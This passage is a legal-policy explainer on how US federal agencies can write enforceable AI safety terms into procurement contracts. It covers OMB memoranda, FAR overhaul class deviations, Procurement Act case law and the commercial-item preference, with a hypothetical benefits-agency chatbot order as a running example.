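# Enforceable safety requirements for AI systems in US government procurement

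## How federal agencies buy AI and what makes a safety term enforceable

The US government buys much of its artificial intelligence from private companies, under the same purchasing law that covers office furniture and medical equipment. An agency that wants assurance about an AI system's safety can add a safety term to the contract. A safety term requires testing, disclosure or safeguards, or limits how the system behaves or how people use it. It needs no new AI legislation, and the supplier agrees to it as part of the contract. Purchasing law also limits what safety terms can achieve, because it favours products already on the commercial market, lets losing bidders challenge a purchase, and leaves most of the enforcement to the agency that wanted the product.

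Federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Much of the public evidence on how they buy it comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO read 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed the officials who ran them. GAO picked the 13 for variety, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

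### The steps of a purchase

A purchase begins when staff in the program office, which will use the system, describe the problem and what a solution has to do. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets government-wide policy on AI purchases. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires an agency at this stage to convene a team from fields such as law, cybersecurity, privacy and data to list the risks. The agency also makes a first judgement on whether it is buying high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The policy applies to solicitations from 30 September 2025 onward, and to older contracts once an agency extends them. It excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and common commercial products with some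 AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text.

Next, contracting staff do market research to find out who sells what, and OMB wants them to see demonstrations in conditions close to real use. The agency also chooses how to buy, which affects the terms it can impose later. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text on sources of supply, an agency whose need a commercial product can meet should look first to existing government-wide contracts. It must use one if OMB's procurement office has designated it for required use, unless a senior contracting official grants an exception. Government-wide contracts include the Multiple Award Schedule (also called the Federal Supply Schedule), a set of standing contracts between vendors and the General Services Administration (GSA), from which agencies order commercial products and services. Agencies also have a practical reason to use existing contracts,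 since senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a new contract can take two years to award.

The agency then issues a solicitation stating what it wants to buy, on what terms, and how it will choose a vendor. Vendors usually first see a safety term in this document. When practicable, the agency must disclose any planned high-impact use in the solicitation, and it must tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide for such a use. Once vendors respond, the agency compares their offers using the criteria it announced, and OMB tells it to test the offered systems to the greatest extent practicable. Some buyers go further, such as the managers of Maven, a Defense Department programme that searches imagery for potential targets, who gave several vendors small contracts to test their systems before committing to larger ones.

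At award, the agency chooses a vendor and the terms become binding. During performance, the vendor delivers, the agency pays and monitors, and an agency official must authorise the system to operate before anyone deploys it. At closeout, the contract winds down, and the agency secures continuing access to its data and moves the data elsewhere if necessary.

Under the overhauled rules in the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), only the contracting officer has authority to sign, change or end a contract for the government. Day-to-day monitoring often falls to a contracting officer's representative, who helps with technical oversight but can't change price, quality, delivery or any other term. If the representative emails a vendor to ask for an extra round of safety testing and the vendor agrees, the government probably can't enforce that commitment unless an official with the right authority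 later adopts it. The contracting officer doesn't have to appoint a representative for a firm fixed-price contract, and GAO found agencies buying commercial AI licences under such contracts.

### Rules, supplements and clauses

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Agencies add their own regulations, called supplements, which may fill gaps in the FAR but may not conflict with it unless a law requires the conflict or the agency has an approved deviation. Individual clauses, the standard or custom paragraphs that go into a particular contract, rank below both.

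The FAR and its supplements mostly instruct officials. With narrow exceptions, a company's obligations to the government come from the clauses in its own contract. OMB's AI policy, for example, requires agencies to obtain certain terms from vendors, but a safety requirement in that policy does not bind a vendor until a contracting officer puts it in the contract. Changes to the FAR ordinarily apply only to solicitations issued after the changes take effect. A contracting officer may add them to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means giving the contractor something in return.

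The FAR is being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council, the four officials who issue it, published model text for each part, and agencies adopted the text through class deviations. A class deviation is an approved departure from acquisition regulations for a whole class of contracts, which an agency can use before formal rulemaking. The Department of Commerce (2025) adopted all the revised parts, 1 through 53, in a single class deviation. GSA (2025) used a class deviation to move the rules for ordering from the Schedule into its own supplement, effective 3 November 2025.

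Formal rulemaking followed. According to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a tracker by the law firm Wiley, the Council proposed rules for 20 parts on 23 June 2026 and for 16 more on 18 September, with a last set still to come, and the proposals go further than the interim text in places. OMB (2026) also describes a sunset process, under which officials must review the rules with public input at least every four years. Under the interim text, any FAR section that no statute requires expires after four years unless the Council renews it. The rules underlying a safety term drafted today may therefore change before a three-year contract ends.

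### Where disputes go

A company with a direct economic interest in a federal purchase can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to a solicitation or an award, with GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. GAO, which also audits AI purchases, hears most protests and issues recommendations, while the court can issue binding orders, for example to halt an award. A protest over a safety term may dispute whether the agency could properly demand it or whether the winning offer satisfied it. Once a contract is in place, disputes between the contractor and the agency over performance or payment are contract claims, which the contractor can take to the same court or to an administrative board of contract appeals. These may include disputes over whether the contractor broke a safety term and what the consequences are. Part 33 of the FAR, which covers protests and disputes, is among the parts under revision,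 according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

### Four kinds of safety term

Safety terms for AI fall roughly into four groups. The sample sentences below do not come from actual contracts. The right-hand column shows how strongly OMB instructs agencies on each group.

| Kind of term | Sample sentence | OMB's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Data and security safeguards | "The contractor shall not use agency data or system outputs to train any model it offers to other customers." | Agencies must include terms on the lawful use of government data |
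| Testing | "The contractor shall give the agency 30 days' access to each new version, for testing on cases the contractor has not seen." | Agencies must secure the ability to monitor and evaluate regularly |
| Disclosure and notice | "The contractor shall notify the contracting officer in writing before it replaces or retrains the model." | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new features |
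| Limits on behaviour or use | "The system shall not recommend that the agency deny a claim." | Agencies may define unacceptable behaviour, and OMB encourages them to make vendors correct it |

OMB's instructions are strongest at the top of the table, on data and testing, where the government has long experience with ordinary software. They are weakest at the bottom, on what the system does. High-impact AI is a partial exception because contracts for it must ensure compliance with a set of minimum risk practices.

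OMB requires an agency that runs its own evaluation to use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not be able to see this data, which should resemble the data in real use as closely as possible. The vendor must also provide the access and time needed for the evaluation. If the vendor does the testing instead, the agency must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

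The kinds of safety term also differ in how a breach is discovered. A testing term produces evidence of whether the contractor has complied. A ban on training with agency data is much harder to police, since the training would happen on the contractor's machines, and a duty to report incidents depends on the contractor reporting against its own interest. How well a limit on the system's behaviour can be enforced depends on the quality of the testing. Serious contracts therefore usually combine several kinds of term.

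It is less clear how often federal agencies write such terms, because counts exist only for states. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency, 3.0% as cybersecurity, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability. These shares are a crude measure, since one well-drafted provision can be more effective than ten vague ones, but they suggest that safety terms do not get into contracts by default.

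### A hypothetical order

The following example is hypothetical. A civilian agency that pays benefits wants a language-model assistant for its caseworkers. The assistant will read case files, answer questions about eligibility rules and draft summaries. The agency places a three-year, $12 million order under the Multiple Award Schedule. Its safety term has three parts:

- The assistant must reach 95% accuracy on a test of 2,000 cases that the agency has assembled, which means at least 1,900 correct answers.
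- The contractor must notify the agency of changes to the model.
- The contractor must report incidents.

If caseworkers lean on the assistant when they decide claims, the agency will probably have to treat it as high-impact AI.

An order of this size follows GSA's *Federal Supply Schedule Ordering Procedures*. The agency posts a request for quotations on GSA's online system or sends it to enough Schedule vendors to reasonably expect three replies. The request must describe the work and the basis for selection, so the safety term belongs there. A quotation is not legally an offer, and the agency can talk to vendors, ask for revised quotations and press for concessions without the formal steps of a full negotiated purchase. It then orders from the vendor that provides the best value.

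The agency places its order under a Schedule contract that GSA negotiated earlier. A GSA contracting officer is responsible for the Schedule contract, and an agency contracting officer is responsible for the order. If the contractor disputes a finding that it missed the 95% mark, the agency's officer normally issues the final decision, but must first consult the GSA officer if the dispute depends on the meaning of a material Schedule term. The Schedule contract may also contain its own AI terms, since GSA designed its AI clause (552.239-7001) for the Schedule and other contract vehicles, according to Alston & Bird's account of the June 2026 draft.

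### Four tests of enforceability

A safety term is enforceable only when it binds the contractor, someone can measure compliance, someone has both the right and the motive to invoke it, and the remedy imposes a loss on the contractor. Federal AI purchases have had problems with each of these conditions.

Agencies sometimes fail to bind the contractor to a safety term. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help communities write hazard mitigation plans. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and this limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to perform post-award testing. In another of GAO's cases, the vendor of a maintenance-tracking system added a chatbot that GSA had never asked for, so there was no obvious occasion to write a safety term for it. The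 hypothetical order includes the safety term, so the term binds the company that accepts the order. If that company is a reseller, the term reaches the model's developer only through flowdown, the prime contractor's duty to pass a contract term on to its subcontractors.

The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly, and officials later found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now writing metrics and model performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. Such requirements are hard to write for AI even without time pressure. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. The benefits agency has built its own test, and "1,900 of 2,000" is easy to measure,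 provided the order also specifies what counts as a correct answer. The terms "incident" and "change to the model" still need definitions.

The right to invoke a term and the motive to do so often belong to different people. After award, the right belongs to the agency, and in practice to its contracting officer, but the agency's motive is mixed. Its program office chose the product, its staff depend on it, and declaring a breach means delay and an awkward explanation. At FEMA, for example, officials saw that a damage-assessment model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but kept no record of it, and FEMA extended the work for another 12 months before eventually retiring the tool. GAO does not suggest that the vendor had broken any term, but an agency without a written record of poor performance would find it hard to prove a breach.

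Outsiders have a motive to hold a vendor to a safety term but limited means of doing so. A rival vendor has good reason to point out that the winner cannot reach 95%, but its chance to do so is a bid protest around the time of the award. The people whose benefits depend on the assistant's answers have the strongest motive, but they ordinarily have no right to enforce a contract between an agency and its supplier.

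The last factor is how much the remedy costs the contractor. OMB encourages agencies to require that a vendor roll back to an earlier version when a new one misses its performance standard, and to tie payment incentives to results. Both can cost a contractor money. Termination can cost it far more, but only if the agency is able to go through with it. Once caseworkers have rebuilt their routines around one assistant and their data is stored in one company's format, ending the order may hurt the agency more than the supplier, and the supplier will know it. OMB requires terms that guard against this lock-in, such as data portability and knowledge transfer, largely because of price and competition. They are not safety terms, but without them the benefits agency's threat to spend its remaining millions elsewhere is not very believable.

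## Finding legal authority for a safety term

An agency usually has the power to put a safety term in a contract, because a contracting officer may ask for almost anything the agency needs and the law does not forbid. It is harder to find authority that requires a reluctant official to include the term and that will survive a lawsuit or a change of administration.

### Six sources of authority

The usual sources of a safety term appear below in rough order of how firmly they bind.

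| Source | Whom it binds before there is a contract | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Agencies, and sometimes companies directly | Congress |
| Regulation (the FAR or an agency supplement) | The officials who buy | The officials who issued it, normally after public comment |
| Class deviation | Officials of the agency that approved it | That agency, at any time |
| Executive order | Agency heads | The President, by signing another |
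| OMB memorandum | Agencies | OMB, by issuing another |
| Contracting officer's judgment | Nobody | The next contracting officer |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. An executive order outranks a class deviation inside the executive branch, and many deviations are issued to carry out a president's order. But a class deviation can prescribe a clause with a number and fixed wording, and a contracting officer who leaves that clause out breaks a purchasing rule. An executive order usually needs further steps before any wording reaches a contract.

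The ranking matters most before the parties sign the contract. After that, a lawful term binds the contractor just as firmly whether Congress required it or a contracting officer devised it.

A contracting officer can also base a safety term on their own judgment of what the agency needs. Under the Competition in Contracting Act, an agency states its own needs and may include restrictive conditions to the extent necessary to meet them. An agency that pays benefits needs correct answers about eligibility, so its contracting officer can require 95% accuracy from an AI assistant for caseworkers without any AI-specific rule. The officer needs a reason for choosing 95% over 90% and should record it in the contract file.

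### What Congress has required

For civilian agencies, Congress has left most of the detail to OMB. The Advancing American AI Act, passed as part of the fiscal 2023 defence authorization act, directs OMB to develop "an initial means" of aligning AI contracts with federal guidance on AI use. The Act also lists subjects for those contracts to address, including privacy, civil rights, data ownership, and the security of training data and algorithms against tampering. OMB cites the Act as the basis for its 2025 acquisition memorandum. A future OMB can rewrite that memorandum, but it can't lawfully stop addressing AI contracts while the Act is in force.

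Congress has been more specific about defence. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as poisoned training data, stolen models and insider threats. The department must then impose it on contractors through its supplement to the FAR or by similar means. Section 1532 requires the department to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, and section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models, with an assessment framework due in June 2027.

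These sections mostly instruct the department. A vendor must meet a section 1513 security standard once its own contract includes it. Congress asked only for a progress update by June 2026. The AI contract templates that the department issued in October 2026 cover the "unbiased AI" principles described below, not the security standards. Congress passes a new authorization act each year, so the fiscal 2027 act can change any of these duties while the department is still carrying them out.

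### The budget office memoranda

OMB's current policy on AI consists of three memoranda. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, M-25-22 governs how they buy it, and M-26-04 adds the unbiased AI principles. The first two date from 3 April 2025 and replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on buying.

An acquisition memorandum can be rescinded soon after it takes effect. As reproduced in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), the older memorandum, M-24-18, applied generally to solicitations issued at least 180 days after 24 September 2024, which was 23 March 2025. OMB rescinded it eleven days later. Its rules on AI that could affect people's rights or safety applied sooner and covered existing contracts, which agencies had to bring into compliance by 1 December 2024. By contrast, M-25-22 covers an existing contract only when the agency renews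 or extends it.

Agencies were still using the newer memoranda in 2026. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks them about waivers under M-25-21, and in late October the Pentagon was issuing instructions for carrying out M-26-04.

Under M-25-21, which OMB titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), agencies "must implement" seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, offer affected people a review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use" of the AI function.

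The benefits agency would struggle to argue that its assistant falls outside these rules. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding claims for critical federal benefits or continued eligibility for them. An official who disagrees must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Having a caseworker make the final decision would not by itself exempt the assistant, because AI can be high-impact under OMB's rules with or without human oversight.

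The agency is responsible for all seven duties, but it can't perform some of them without the vendor. An impact assessment has to cover the data used to design and train the system, and monitoring has to detect changes to the system after deployment. The agency can do part of the testing from outside by asking the assistant questions and recording the answers, which OMB accepts when an agency has no access to the underlying model. For the rest, it needs the vendor's cooperation and therefore a contract term requiring it.

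A chief AI officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad because an agency can describe many kinds of delay as an impediment. The officer can't delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

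*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions on particular uses. A waiver removes the agency's internal reason to insist on a safety term, but if a contract already contains one, the vendor remains bound by it until the contracting officer changes the contract.

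In M-25-22, OMB says that agencies "must include terms" on a list of subjects "where applicable". The list, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), covers data and intellectual property, privacy, protection against vendor lock-in, compliance with M-25-21 and ongoing testing. Contracts must "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. They must also allow regular evaluation, for example every quarter, and must not stop officials from telling colleagues how the vendor tests its product or sharing the results.

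M-25-22 uses weaker wording for performance standards ("are encouraged") and notice of new features ("should consider"). The benefits agency must therefore secure the right to run its 2,000 cases, but it does not have to set a pass mark or require notice of new features. The memo's list of contract terms does not include incident reports. Most of the hypothetical safety term depends on the contracting officer's judgment, with some support from OMB.

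**Unbiased AI principles (M-26-04).** Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Both principles limit how a system behaves, so a contract term that applies them is a safety term.

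OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) turned the executive order into instructions for agencies. Since 11 December 2025, agencies "must ensure" that any solicitation or order for a language model includes contractual requirements on the principles. This applies to the benefits agency because it is placing an order under an existing Schedule contract. Unlike M-25-22, the memo has no exception for common commercial products, and it requires agencies to ask about language models inside other software they buy.

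Agencies "must request" four things from the vendor:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a developer's summary of matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency "may decide" that it needs more information, such as details of safety filters or of the vendor's own attempts to provoke biased output. Where practicable, it "should" add the requirements to existing contracts before extending them. It also "should" label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so it can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

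This paperwork is useful for safety in general because a model card may disclose risks unrelated to ideology, but it is the vendor's account of its own product. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. A three-year order signed in early 2027 would run about two years past that date, and its terms would remain in force.

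### How a memorandum reaches a contract

OMB supervises agencies but has no general power to regulate the companies that sell to them. In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB limits the memorandum to agencies' own use of AI and disclaims any effect on the public's rights or duties. A vendor is therefore bound by a duty in an OMB memorandum only if its contract contains the same duty. A person who loses benefits after a bad AI answer can't enforce the memorandum. If an agency leaves out a term that OMB requires, OMB, auditors and Congress can press the agency to correct the omission.

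Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls documents of this kind "intermediate instruments", which convert broad principles into structures and procedures that officials can use. In procurement, agencies must also turn those procedures into contract clauses, and they have done so in different ways.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, says they "will incorporate" a fixed clause in all applicable solicitations and contracts. The clause also flows down to subcontractors at every tier. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, but for now it excludes the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories. Its scope extends beyond ideology, and officials should also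 require minimum accuracy thresholds and notice of updates.

Under a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department may tailor the memo's "adaptable templates" to the risk of a purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Two Pentagon contracts may therefore put the same principle into different words and give the government different rights.

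GSA added its AI clause to its acquisition regulation through a class deviation. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it took effect on 19 October 2026. They may also choose to add it to existing contracts. Of the three methods, GSA's gives the most uniform result for the many agencies that buy through its contracts, but a legal defect in it would affect all of those agencies.

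### The limits of presidential power over contracts

Presidents who want a term in every federal contract usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Its stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services, and it lets the President prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors. The court required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the President's policy and the goals of economy and efficiency in procurement. For four decades, courts mostly found that link readily.

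In September 2021 President Biden relied on the Procurement Act to order agencies to require Covid-19 vaccination for contractors' workers, on the theory that healthier workers miss fewer days and so contractors can deliver at lower cost. Three appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his authority. The Eleventh Circuit, in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), accepted that agencies may set requirements for particular projects but found no power to impose a public health rule on all projects. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing system, not of each contractor's own operations. The Fifth Circuit wanted clearer authority from Congress for a measure that reached workers' private medical decisions. A Ninth Circuit panel disagreed with all three and upheld the mandate in 2023, but the court vacated that decision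 as moot after Biden revoked the order.

Appeals courts also split over the $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers, which Biden ordered in 2021. The Tenth Circuit upheld the order in *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), accepting that better pay could reduce turnover and improve the work. The Fifth Circuit also upheld it in 2025, although it had rejected the vaccine mandate. A Ninth Circuit panel disagreed in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), holding that the Act's statement of purpose gives the President no power by itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Bradford*, and President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025.

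Most safety terms should fare better in court than either mandate, because they concern what the government is buying. If the assistant gives wrong answers about eligibility, the agency makes wrong payments and then pays staff to handle appeals. A term requiring accurate answers is therefore directly linked to economy, and it also satisfies the Eleventh Circuit's concern because it belongs to a particular project. The legal risk grows as a term becomes less related to the product. An order that made every federal AI vendor adopt a company-wide safety policy, covering even models it sells only to the public, would be much more like the vaccine mandate.

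The government's remedies may need their own justification. Executive Order 14398, which President Trump signed in 2026, covers diversity, equity and inclusion activities by federal contractors. It requires contractors to acknowledge that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for defrauding the government. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398*, challengers argue that this acknowledgement lacks a sufficient link to economy and efficiency. M-26-04 also tells agencies to label its requirements as material to payment, so a ruling for the challengers could affect AI contracts.

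The order's critics have not won so far. Wiessner (2026), in *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*, reported that a federal judge declined to block the order on 14 October. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reported that the judge found the critics had not shown a likely violation of free speech. That argument is separate from the one about the Procurement Act.

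Presidential policy can also conflict with another statute. Biden ordered agencies to require project labor agreements (collective agreements with unions) on large construction projects. The FAR Council made this a regulation after public comment, so the requirement had about as strong a procedural basis as a presidential policy can have. Construction companies still won their challenge in *MVL USA, Inc. v. United States*, which the Court of Federal Claims decided in January 2025. Agencies' own market research had found that the agreements would reduce competition and raise costs, and one agency had deleted those findings and inserted the requirement because of the government-wide policy. An agency that adds an AI safety term against its own market research, only because OMB told it to, is open to the same criticism.

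### The duty to ask for public comment

Ordinary administrative law exempts contract matters from public comment, but a separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, requires it for any procurement "policy, regulation, procedure, or form" that relates to spending appropriated funds and has a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. The agency must publish the text in the Federal Register and take comments for at least 30 days, and the text normally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. An official may waive these steps in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but the measure is then temporary, and the agency must still publish it and invite comments.

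The statute has no exception for class deviations. The FAR has long allowed deviations to meet an agency's specific needs, which makes sense for a local departure from a general rule. Deviations are less suitable when agencies use them to impose a new duty on thousands of companies.

A pending case raises this problem. The FAR Council carried out the DEI order through a deviation clause. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398 With FAR 52.222-90* (2026) reports that agencies put the clause in new contracts from 24 April 2026 and had until 24 July to seek contractors' agreement to add it to old ones. If a contractor refused, the contracting officer was to consider ending the contract. According to the National Law Review, the Council estimated that the clause would affect up to 640,000 contracts and subcontracts. The Council acknowledged that it had not yet taken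 public comment but said it "intends to conduct rulemaking".

A coalition of states that hold federal contracts sued in Maryland. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Maryland v. Hegseth*, the states allege that the Council skipped the comment process that section 1707 requires, and they ask the court to set aside the agencies' actions. They also argue, according to Ogletree Deakins, that a class deviation may serve only the specific needs of one agency. Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO* reports that the government asked the court in September to dismiss the suit, arguing that the order falls within settled law.

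The states' reading of section 1707 seems more natural, since a clause that changes hundreds of thousands of contracts plainly has effects outside the government. There is little precedent, however. In *Tesoro Hawaii v. United States* (2005), fuel suppliers challenged a price-adjustment clause for which the Defense Department had issued a deviation. The Federal Circuit upheld the clause because the FAR already permitted it, and so did not resolve the status of the deviation. A broad ruling for the states would also unsettle much more than one clause, because agencies have been using class deviations to carry out the whole FAR overhaul.

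GSA's AI clause has a better record on public comment than the DEI clause. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reported that GSA released a first draft on 6 March 2026 through its process for updating Schedule contracts and allowed only two weeks for comments, until 20 March. A second round in the summer drew more than 75 comments, and GSA changed the text in response. GSA can argue that contractors have had the opportunity to comment that the statute is meant to give them.

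A challenger would also have good arguments. GSA (2026) describes its regulation as containing policies with "a significant effect beyond the internal operating procedures of GSA", which closely matches the test in section 1707. GSA also promises that formal rulemaking with "a full notice and comment period" will follow its deviations, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it has already completed the process. The September text differs from the summer draft, so companies could say they never saw the wording that now binds them.

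The Energy Department looks more exposed. Its letter took effect the day it was issued, requires the same clause in every contract it covers, and applies that clause to subcontractors at every tier. The Pentagon's templates are probably safer because officials can adapt them, although calling compliance mandatory weakens that defence.

A successful challenge would most likely stop officials from putting the clause in future contracts. Companies that have already signed are in a weaker position because they agreed to the clause, though courts have sometimes rewritten contracts whose clauses broke procurement law. A term written for one purchase is hard to challenge under section 1707 because it is not a general policy. The benefits agency's 95% test, which has the lowest-ranking source of authority in the table, is one such term.

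### When a court reads in a missing clause

Under *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a clause required by regulation can bind a contractor even if the contract omits it. The Army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and the contractor claimed the profits it would have made. The contract lacked a required clause that would have allowed the government to end it for its own convenience and ruled out those profits. The Court of Claims read the clause in anyway, reasoning that the regulations had the force of law and the parties could not contract around them.

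Under the modern Christian doctrine, a court can read a clause into a contract if the clause is mandatory and expresses "a significant or deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy". In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Federal Circuit used the doctrine to read bonding requirements into construction contracts. Congress had required such bonds since the 1930s to protect the government if a builder failed and to protect the builder's suppliers.

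The OMB memoranda fail the first condition. M-25-22 and M-26-04 list subjects for contract terms but leave the wording to agencies, so a court would have no specific clause to read into a contract. The Pentagon's templates have the same problem. Energy's clause has fixed wording and contracting officers must use it, but it rests on an internal letter, not a regulation with the force of law.

GSA's clause is a stronger candidate because it has a number, fixed wording and a place in an acquisition regulation. But it is still a class deviation that GSA can withdraw at any time. GSA's officers could also choose whether to add it to contracts awarded before the effective date, so it was never mandatory for those contracts. The second condition is another obstacle, because GSA substantially revised the clause between June and September 2026 and a court would hesitate to call such a recent policy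 deeply ingrained.

A new clause could still qualify as "significant", because the test offers that as an alternative. The best prospect is probably a future defence clause under section 1513, since Congress itself ordered the security standards and they protect military systems. Even then, a court would have to accept that AI security is a basic policy of federal purchasing, as bonding and termination rights are.

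None of this could help the benefits agency if its contracting officer forgot to include the accuracy test in the contract. No regulation requires 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000, so no court could read that threshold into the contract. The agency would have to ask the vendor to accept it after award, and would probably have to pay for it.

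## Fitting a safety term into a commercial purchase

A contracting officer who includes the accuracy test still has to fit it into the rules for buying commercial goods. Congress wants agencies to buy what companies already sell, on roughly the terms those companies offer other customers. This affects which AI systems the benefits agency can choose and how much it can ask of the supplier.

### The preference for commercial products

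The preference for commercial products and services comes from the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. The House passed the Act 425 to 0, according to a brief by four Members of Congress (2025) supporting Percipient.ai in a dispute over who may sue to enforce the preference. The preference now appears in 10 U.S.C. 3453 for the Defense Department and 41 U.S.C. 3307 for civilian agencies, and the two sections impose largely the same duties.

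An agency must, to the maximum extent practicable, state its needs as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics, and define them so that commercial products can compete. It must then buy a commercial product if one is suitable. If none is suitable, the agency must look for a "nondevelopmental item", which is usually something a company has already developed for a government customer.

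The definition of a commercial product is broad. The product must be of a type that people or businesses use for non-governmental purposes, and a company must have sold, licensed or offered it to the public. It remains commercial after modifications that sellers customarily make for their customers, and after minor ones for the government that do not significantly alter its function. A language model would normally remain commercial after being connected to the agency's eligibility manuals, or after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) if the supplier sells that service to other customers. A new model trained from scratch on records the agency had vetted probably would not qualify as commercial.

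Before it writes new specifications or solicits a large contract, an agency must do market research "appropriate to the circumstances". The defence statute adds large orders under existing contracts. The agency must then use the research to determine whether there are commercial products that

- meet its requirements,
- could meet them after modification, or
- could meet them if the agency changed the requirements "to a reasonable extent".

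An agency may commission something custom-built if it has rationally answered no to all three questions for both commercial and nondevelopmental items. It can also buy a commercial core and pay for custom work on top.

Agencies face pressure to relax safety terms because requirements can be changed. Suppose the best assistant on the market scores 92% on the benefits agency's 2,000 cases, 60 correct answers short of the required score. Before commissioning a custom system, the agency has to consider whether it could accept 92%, perhaps with closer review by caseworkers. If it decides that it can't, it needs a reason, such as an estimate of the wrong payments the extra errors would cause.

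Congress expected the preference for commercial products to save money on testing. A Senate report on the 1994 bill said that buying proven products could "reduce the need for detailed design specifications or expensive product testing". That reasoning applies better to word processors than to language models. The supplier of a commercial model chose its training data, trained it to refuse certain requests and set its safety filters before the agency bought it. Other customers have tested the model on their own work, but those tests are weak evidence of how it handles benefit rules. The agency can choose among the models on sale and adjust whatever settings the supplier exposes, but it can't change how a model was trained.

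The current rules for commercial purchases are in Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, and several of them push the same way:

- Agencies may not use cost-reimbursement contracts, which pay a contractor's costs as they arise and are a common way to fund open-ended research. An agency that wants a supplier to develop a new kind of safeguard will struggle to pay for that work in a commercial contract.
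- Agencies must generally not require a supplier to provide technical information about commercial software that it does not customarily give the public. This makes it harder to obtain the training-data details that OMB wants in an impact assessment of high-impact AI.
- For commercial services, agencies must rely on the contractor to do the testing needed before it presents the service to the government.

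These rules do not require an agency to accept an unsafe product. The preference for commercial products applies only to those that meet the agency's needs, and some safety terms fit it well. The 95% accuracy threshold is a performance requirement, which the statute favours, and any supplier can try to meet it. A requirement to train the model by a particular method is a design specification and could exclude every product on the market.

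### Palantir and the Army's intelligence system

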